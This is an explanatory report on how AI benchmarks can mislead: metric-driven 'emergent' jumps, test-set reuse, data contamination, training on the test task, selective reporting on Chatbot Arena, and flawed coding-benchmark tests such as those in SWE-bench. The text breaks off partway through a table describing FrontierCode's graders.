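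This matters for a dispute about whether large models suddenly gain new abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper lists dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero at sizes below 13 billion parameters, and scores rose sharply from that size. If such jumps are real, a larger model could also gain a dangerous ability without warning.

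Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in ability seen in larger models come from the metric. They had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with size, but when they rescored the same outputs by counting the wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did slightly better than chance.

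Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of those abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Both metrics are very common, so part of that share may reflect how often people use them. In a more direct test, they took multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps and switched to the Brier score, which takes the model's probabilities into account. The jumps disappeared. They also created a jump on purpose by training networks to reconstruct small pictures and counting the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff. As the networks grew, that count rose abruptly, even though the average error fell smoothly.

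Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match could disguise gradual progress. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a 2023 blog post, Jason Wei replied that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and a close answer such as 37 doesn't help. He agreed that a smoother metric would be very useful if it could predict the jump, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

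Heineman and colleagues later tried something close to this, using models of up to one billion parameters to predict how much probability a 13-billion-parameter model would give to correct answers. They then used that probability to predict the larger model's ordinary score. The prediction was off by 4.3% of the true score on MMLU, 23.6% on MBPP and 38.6% on GSM8K. So smooth metrics can sometimes predict the scores people care about, but they did much worse on tasks where the model has to write a whole program or solution.

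Other experiments found jumps that a smoother metric didn't remove. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and tracked their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese tests, models of every size performed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. On MMLU and the Chinese exam C-Eval, the probability of the correct answer also stayed flat until that point. Models with the same loss performed alike whatever their size, so size seems to matter mainly because it helps a model reach a lower loss.

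In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sums of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, even when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump by chance, if one model fell in the failing group and the next larger one in the successful group.

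The same pattern appeared on MMLU when researchers erased part of a 500-million-parameter model and retrained 80 copies of it. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored 25% or more. All 80 copies of a model three times as large scored around 25% or higher. Nobody has repeated this with the largest models, because training even one costs so much.

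The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps and leave others. That seems right. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a metric can make steady progress look like a jump, but they never claimed that this explains every case. Exact match is better for deciding whether a model is ready to do a job, while a metric with partial credit is better for helping developers notice that a model that scores zero on exact match may be close to succeeding.

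## What happens to a test once developers compete on it?

Competition mostly pushes test scores up, while chance can push them either way. Some of the increase is real progress. The rest can come from adaptive overfitting, where developers repeatedly choose models by their scores on a test set until the models suit its particular examples, or from contamination, where test questions or answers get into the training data. Developers can also train models on the kind of task a test uses, or publish only the best of many results.

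### Reusing a test set

In theory, reusing a test set can make its scores unreliable. If a competitor submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the best set will score about 51.6%. But a competitor who sees every score can reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then take the majority answer to each question across all 1,000 sets. The result will score about 60% on this test, although it would still get only 50% on new questions. This works because each score gives a little information about the right answers, and the majority vote combines this information. Hardt and Recht's textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), explains that the usual statistical guarantees fail once people build models with knowledge of earlier scores on the test.

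Researchers had been tuning models on the same ImageNet photographs for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured the damage. They built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. These are some of the results when a model gets only one guess per photograph:

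| Model | Original test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, a method from before neural networks took over | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet, the winning network of 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet, the best on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Chance can't explain drops of this size, because a score on 10,000 photographs has a margin of only about one point. If adaptive overfitting had caused them, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Each extra point on the original test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could bring the scores almost back to their original level by using only the easiest of their candidate photographs. The new test was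 therefore probably just harder. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures, where scores fell by 3 to 15 points.

Because the new photographs were harder by an unknown amount, the drop could still hide a small overfitting effect. Contests on the website Kaggle offer a cleaner comparison. Organisers show competitors their scores on one set of test data during the contest, then choose the winner using a second, secret set. Rebecca Roelofs led a follow-up study of about a hundred of these contests. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that rankings on the public set predicted rankings on the secret set remarkably well.

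*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) tested what happens when developers break the textbook rule against choosing a model's settings on the test set. The experiment trained 36,000 models, covering eight designs on each of five benchmarks, and tried 30 combinations of settings at a time. Choosing the settings on the test set instead of a validation set raised the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on the other benchmarks. When every model got this advantage, only two pairs of nearly equal models swapped places. When only one model got it, the ranking changed much more, and that model would have overtaken a rival in 18 of 40 cases. The settings were random, however, and a developer who studies each score before choosing what to try next could overfit more.

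Real reuse does much less harm than the voting trick for several reasons. Developers are usually trying to build a better model, not to extract the answers. Models also tend to make similar mistakes, which *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) identifies as a protection. If two models disagree on only a few photographs, chance can create only a small gap between their scores. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that overfitting through reuse is also harder when there are many possible answers. On ImageNet, a wrong guess rules out just one of 1,000 categories.

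In *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not their scores. His group tested this with ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet only in its size and number of categories. The group chose the images from a noisy web crawl using only the text of their captions. Well-known model designs trained from scratch on ImageNot ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

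Stable rankings help someone choosing between designs, but not someone who needs to know how often a model will be wrong. A model that scored 83% on ImageNet scored 72% on photographs that researchers had collected to be as similar as possible to ImageNet's. Claims that a model has passed human accuracy, or is reliable enough to use, depend on the score itself rather than the ranking. Hardt also warns that rankings may not be as stable for language models. In the ImageNet contest, everyone trained on the same photographs, whereas developers of language models choose their own data and often keep it secret.

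### Contamination

Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, and many benchmarks are on the web. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) investigates how much this inflates scores. It introduces GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems made as a counterpart to GSM8K, the set of school word problems. People wrote all of the new problems without help from a language model, and a second group solved each one independently to check the answer.

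A new test is only useful if its difficulty matches the old one's, and the ImageNet copy's did not. Zhang and colleagues matched their new test to GSM8K on the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, hardly better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test may be slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both tests.

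The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model near 80%, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a 2-point drop but not an 8-point one. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop.

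Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops in score, with a rank correlation of 0.6. This suggests they had memorised some of it, but much of the variation could have other causes, such as training on similar problems. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, so it hadn't only memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models had also seen GSM8K but were good enough to solve the new problems anyway. As evidence, they note that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

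Checks on newer models are less careful. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used a statistical test for memorised text on four small open models. The share of GSM8K problems it flagged ranged from 21% for Gemma-2-2B to 78% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct. It flagged none in a version that kept the wording and numbers but changed what the arithmetic operations meant. This control is clever but imperfect, because the changed solutions are also stranger. The test also measures only whether a model has probably seen a problem, not how many points this added to its score.

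Another approach is to use questions newer than the model's training data. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a reasoning model whose training data ended in July 2024. The model solved 58.5% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition for 1983 to 2024, but only 36.7% of those from February 2025. The paper attributes this gap mostly to the new problems being harder, although such a gap can look like strong evidence of memorising. The model finished reasoning on 62% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones, and it solved every new problem that it finished.

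Among problems on which the model never finished reasoning, it still answered 6.6% of the old ones correctly but none of the new ones, which was the clearest sign of memorization. If memorization explains all of those correct answers, it added about 2.5 points to the old score, a small part of the 22-point gap. It could also have helped on problems the model did finish. The comparison can't show how much of the gap came from contamination, because there were only 30 new problems and nobody had matched their difficulty to that of the old ones.

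### Practising for the type of test

A developer can remove every test question from the training data and still prepare a model for the test. One way is to add question-and-answer examples to pretraining. Another is to choose the data mixture by its benchmark results, as Google did for its Gemma models and Meta did for Llama 3. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). They don't regard it as cheating, but it makes models hard to compare if some have had more of this training than others.

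Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, which their developers classed as only pretrained, from before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to describe such practices in their reports. The newer models scored higher for the same amount of pretraining compute. The researchers then finetuned all 56 models on the same practice material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. In a separate experiment, they finetuned only older models and compared them with copies that had not been finetuned.

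| Difference in points, at equal computing | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Gap after all models had the same practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models' gain from practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |

Practice alone could therefore produce a lead like that of the newer models, and equal practice removed it. To check whether memorised answers could explain the lead, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of the questions. In the usual MMLU format, a model gets four lettered options and picks a letter. In the new format, it gets only the question, and the researchers check which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation. In this format, older and newer models scored within about a point of each other on MMLU and two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. When the researchers turned ARC and HellaSwag into lettered multiple choice,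 the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Memorising the answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably just become better at multiple choice.

The case is less clear for mathematics. Hundreds of thousands of worked examples may teach a model some mathematics as well as the format of the test. If older and newer models score equally after such training, it could mean that the newer models had already learned real skills, which the training then taught the older ones.

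Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that the correction shrinks the apparent progress between model generations since November 2023 to about a sixth of its original size. They measure progress for a given amount of computing, so the estimate doesn't imply that the best models had stopped improving. Newer models also often match larger, older ones while costing less to run. Before the correction, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models looked no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families improved with computing in much the same way.

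Training on practice examples also affects the sudden jumps in ability that Schaeffer and colleagues attributed to metrics. On MMLU, the older models began to beat guessing at about 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they began to beat guessing at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations of pretraining, roughly a twentieth as much. Switching to the Brier score did not remove the jump.

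Giving every model the same practice before a test also makes benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, finetuned 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks. The average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means the share of model pairs they ranked in the same order rose from about 76% to 88%. A company that plans to finetune a model for its own task would probably want the ranking after practice. Someone who will use the model as it is should care about the ranking before practice, because it reflects the preparation the model already has.

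The main difficulty is finding the right training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) finetuned one model on different reasoning datasets, and its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They therefore propose training on the test questions themselves, with the answers hidden. The model first trains on one question with its answer. It then answers the other questions many times and is rewarded for the answer it gives most often to each.

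On mathematics tests, models that other researchers had finetuned for reasoning led their 7-billion-parameter base model by 27 points on average. This lead almost vanished once the base model and the finetuned models had all been trained this way. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported gain came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But their method is also reinforcement learning, so it may have given the base model the same improvement the others already had. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead.

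### Reporting only the best result

A developer can also get a misleading score without changing a model at all. Suppose a laboratory has 10 equally good versions and tests each with a standard error of 1.8 points, as for a model that passes 80% of 500 tasks. The highest of 10 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The best version should therefore score about 1.54 × 1.8, or 2.8 points, too high. The excess grows with the number of versions, but more and more slowly:

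| Versions tested | Expected excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points |
| 27 | 3.6 points |
| 50 | 4.0 points |

This assumes that the errors are independent, but versions of one model often succeed or fail on the same tasks, which reduces the excess. If the standard error of the gap between two versions equals that of a single score, which Wang found is typical for pairs of models, the best score of 10 versions is about 2 points too high. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many versions the laboratory tested.

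The best-known dispute about selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model using the Bradley-Terry method, which takes the strength of the opponents into account. On its scale, a model with a lead of D points should win a share of its contests (ignoring ties) equal to

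1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about 2 million of these contests. It found that a few companies were testing many unreleased versions on the site and could publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions there shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how much this could help, the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

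Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The site's operator, LMArena (now called Arena), had its own reputation to defend. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks the higher score is exploiting that noise.

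LMArena had a better objection about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of nearly 11. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 21 points too high, enough to pass several close rivals but far less than the simulated gain of 100.

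If the versions differ, some of the gain is real, because the company has found the one voters like best. According to The Decoder, LMArena's operators said on X that helping models suit millions of people's preferences is a good thing. But voters' preferences are not the same as general quality, and a version tuned for them may not be the one the public gets. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference. They then added the version the public could download.

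The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, but LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* had described anonymous tests of unreleased models. LMArena said that anyone could enter several versions if it had capacity, but promised to state this explicitly in future, which suggests that smaller developers could easily have missed it.

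Private testing also gives companies users' prompts, which they can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a finetuning mixture from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Still, training on Arena data had a large effect on this one type of test.

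### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest defence against contamination is to keep the test private. But outsiders then can't look for wrong answers or badly chosen questions, so they have to trust whoever runs it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on private evaluators. The test also isn't fully private, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's computers. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%. They also set aside a few extra problems, which they never sent to any company, in case the rest leaked.

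Newly written or date-stamped questions keep answers out of earlier training data, but someone has to keep writing them, and each new set may be harder or easier than the last, which makes scores hard to compare from year to year. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests preparing several test sets in advance and turning each into a validation set after one round of a contest. If organisers split one large pool at random, the sets will be about equally hard, but they have to pay for all of them at the start. Some benchmarks instead collect new questions that current models get wrong. Hardt's group proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

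Contest organisers can also limit how often people submit or how precisely they see their scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call these limits poorly understood and propose a leaderboard that shows a new score only when a submission clearly beats the same competitor's previous best. This would defeat the trick with 1,000 random answer sets, because most of them would reveal nothing new. But honest competitors also lose information, since they can't tell whether a failed idea was slightly worse or much worse. A competitor can also get around the rule by using many accounts. According to a calculation in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the error the same, and about eightfold to halve it.

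None of these measures stops a developer from practising for the type of test. Giving every model the same practice addresses that, but it requires suitable training data and permission to finetune the models, and companies often don't allow finetuning of their strongest ones.

To counter selective reporting, Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every private result and capping how many versions a company can test at once, for example at three. Companies might then test fewer unfinished models in public, and users would have less influence on which version they get. Arena chose a milder rule. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as of April 2026 companies could still test several versions and receive the results privately. If they release one, its score is preliminary until it has received enough new votes. If a model's first 3,000 votes put it 11 points too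 high by luck, another 3,000 should cut the excess to about 5.5 points. New votes would not correct the score of a model its developer had tuned to please Arena's voters, because they come from the same kind of people.

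## What have coding benchmarks shown about passing tests as a measure of good code?

Researchers have repeatedly had to repair coding benchmarks because the tests passed incorrect programs and failed correct ones. This has happened even though programming looks like one of the easiest skills to measure, since researchers can run a program and grade what it does instead of asking a person or another model for an opinion.

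### From matching text to running programs

In 2021 most researchers still graded generated code by comparing its text with a human solution, sometimes using BLEU, the word-matching formula from machine translation. This works badly for code because two programs can do the same job with hardly a line in common, and one wrong symbol can break a program that otherwise matches the human solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and found that its wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than its correct ones.

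Chen and colleagues graded Codex by running its programs on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. One asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from zero, so [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12. The model's function has to pass every test for the problem, and there are 7.7 tests per problem on average. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of the public code on the code-sharing site GitHub, which already held solutions to many published exercises.

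To estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, they generated n programs for each problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k programs that contain no correct one. Suppose 3 of 10 programs are correct. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 possible groups, of which 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. A benchmark score is the average pass@k over all problems. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83 for the same example, and its estimates are too low on average.

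On a single attempt, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems, while GPT-3, which was not trained specifically on code, solved none. A version finetuned on correct functions solved 37.7% on one attempt and 77.5% within 100 attempts. The 77.5% figure is only useful to someone who can tell which of the 100 programs works. When Chen and colleagues submitted the program to which the model gave the highest average probability for each problem, it solved 44.5%.

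The choice of k in pass@k also affects how developers set up a model. For one of the smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 but 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts help when only one has to be right. A developer who chose the temperature for pass@100 would make the model worse for a programmer who sees a single suggestion.

### Adding more tests

Code can pass a handful of tests and still be wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a HumanEval problem that asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the shared elements and then turned them into a set, a Python structure that removes repeats but doesn't preserve order. The order happened to come out right on HumanEval's tests, but the function fails when both lists are [6, 8, 1],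 for which the correct answer is [1, 6, 8].

Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus to catch such mistakes. It gives ChatGPT the reference solution and prompts it for inputs that might expose errors, then makes many variations on them, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. After discarding inputs the problem doesn't allow, it runs the model's program and the reference solution on the rest and compares their outputs. This increased the average number of tests per problem from 9.6, by their count, to 764.

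"Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?" regraded 26 models on the HumanEval benchmark with a larger set of tests. The largest drop in pass@k was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k. The ranking changed too. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, beat ChatGPT on the larger set of tests but not on the original one. A developer who relied on the original scores could have picked a worse model.

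The choice of tests mattered more than the number. About 16 tests per problem, chosen partly because other models' wrong programs had failed them, worked almost as well as the full 764. Adding tests also doesn't help if the reference solution is wrong, and Liu and colleagues found errors in some of HumanEval's.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

HumanEval's problems are short exercises, while programmers spend much of their time changing existing software. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task begins with an issue (a bug report or request) that a programmer later resolved with a pull request, which is a proposed code change that the project's maintainers review before merging. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, which is a set of edits to that code.

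The grader then runs two groups of tests hidden from the model, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass after the human fix is applied, so they check whether the model's patch solves the problem. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test in both groups.

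Programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix may fail them even if it is just as good. In a task from the software library scikit-learn, the issue describes a setting called "copy" that the library ignores. The project's programmers added a warning that the setting was obsolete. The test requires the exact text of that warning, although the issue contains no request for a warning and the programmers chose the wording in a discussion that the model can't read.

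False negatives like this worried OpenAI because it used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work autonomously, which its safety framework treats as a possible risk. A test that rejects good patches makes a model look less capable, and therefore less risky, than it is. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each task. It dropped any task in which at least one of the three found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

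With the best openly available agent software, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new benchmark had fewer long tasks, which explains some of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if OpenAI had mostly removed tasks that were close to impossible.

### Two audits by OpenAI

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws, despite the earlier review.

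In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow: they required details that a correct patch didn't need. One task was to make a tool in the pylint project read Python's type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the human programmer created for the fix. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working patch that gives the function another name fails before the tests run.

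In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the task didn't ask for. One pull request in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three faults in a function that finds roots. The task based on it describes only one, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed because of the other two.

At least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%, are flawed. OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, so it probably found most of the tasks with unfair tests, but nobody re-examined the other 362. Some of those may have the opposite flaw, with tests so weak that bad patches pass, and an audit of tasks that models fail is unlikely to catch this.

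OpenAI also found that models had memorized some of the answers. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. One of these, from the web framework Django, requires a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting with this name around version 4.1.

To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the human fix or exact details of the task description in some cases. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word, and Gemini needed only a task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked hints, a separate model checked the clearest cases for leaks.

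OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. This goes further than the published evidence, because the questioning shows that models remember some tasks but not how many points this adds to their scores. The 31 near-impossible tasks give a rough idea of the scale. They account for 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in six months, though some of the successes on them may have been good guesses. This was still reason enough to stop comparing models by small differences near the top of the leaderboard. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

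That recommendation lasted five months. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI audited that benchmark too. This time an automated filter first screened every task and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then had each of these reviewed twice, once by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, and once by five experienced engineers.

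| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter picked out |
| Judged flawed | 82 | 200 by agents, 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | at least 16% | 27% or 34% |

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some have misleading descriptions, or tests that are too narrow or too wide. Others have tests that cover too little, so an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers considered this last flaw the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

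Models can pass some broken tasks. If they had failed every one, the best score could not have been much above 70%. Even not counting tasks with weak tests, the engineers judged about 25% of the benchmark unfair to models in some way, but the best model failed fewer than 20% of all tasks. It must therefore have passed some tests that the engineers thought a good patch could easily fail, whether by guessing what the tests checked for, following the project's conventions closely or remembering the answer.

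OpenAI traces the flaws in both benchmarks to their source material. People who write issues and pull requests discuss the work as they go, so the description, the fix and the tests often don't match. OpenAI now recommends benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Both audits dealt mostly with good patches that fail tests. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite problem of bad patches that pass. They cite experiments by METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do, in which high-scoring models often wrote patches that maintainers would not accept.

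In a study published in March 2026, METR had four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They decided whether to merge each one or ask for changes, and gave their main reason.

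Maintainers can be inconsistent or strict, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so the researchers divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%, meaning that its patches were accepted half as often as the human ones.

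After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with 35 points before it. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the software or didn't fix the problem, even though they had passed every test. GPT-5 passed the tests on about as many tasks as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but wrote noticeably worse code, which a developer looking only at test results would have missed.

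The size of the gap is less certain than the study's margins of error suggest, because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap between roughly 16 and 30 points, a large gap even at the low end.

METR also found that scores from maintainers were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests. This result is much weaker, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When the researchers included only models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

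The researchers stress that the study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments from a maintainer and revise the patch. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The review was also unrealistic because the maintainers were looking at old issues, couldn't use the automated checks they normally rely on, and might have recognised some of the human patches. They also ignored whether a patch included its own tests, and this helped the models.

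METR found very few false negatives, which seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have merged a patch for only one issue. The findings differ partly because OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge a particular patch, which might have been wrong for other reasons. The maintainers' standard was also stricter than correctness. They rejected more than half of the model patches that had passed the tests, so they would probably have rejected many that failed unfairly too.

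The samples also differed. OpenAI concentrated on the tasks that o3 often failed, where unfair tests are most likely, while METR's sample came from three of the twelve projects. METR found one false negative in 27 cases, so the true rate could be as high as about 19%. Both findings can be right, but METR's sample is too small to show that false negatives are rare.

Software can also have faults that neither ordinary tests nor a busy maintainer would notice. Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.6 Sol model passed the functional tests on 70.9% of real-world tasks but the security tests on only 23.5%. Endor Labs sells security products and has an interest in such results, but the gap illustrates why functionality and security need separate tests.

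### FrontierCode's graders

Lu and colleagues at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, introduced FrontierCode in June 2026 to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's work. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro because the model is supposed to work out the rest from the code and the project's guidelines, as a new contributor would.

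Each task combines several kinds of grader:

| What it checks | How it checks |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Runs hidden tests |
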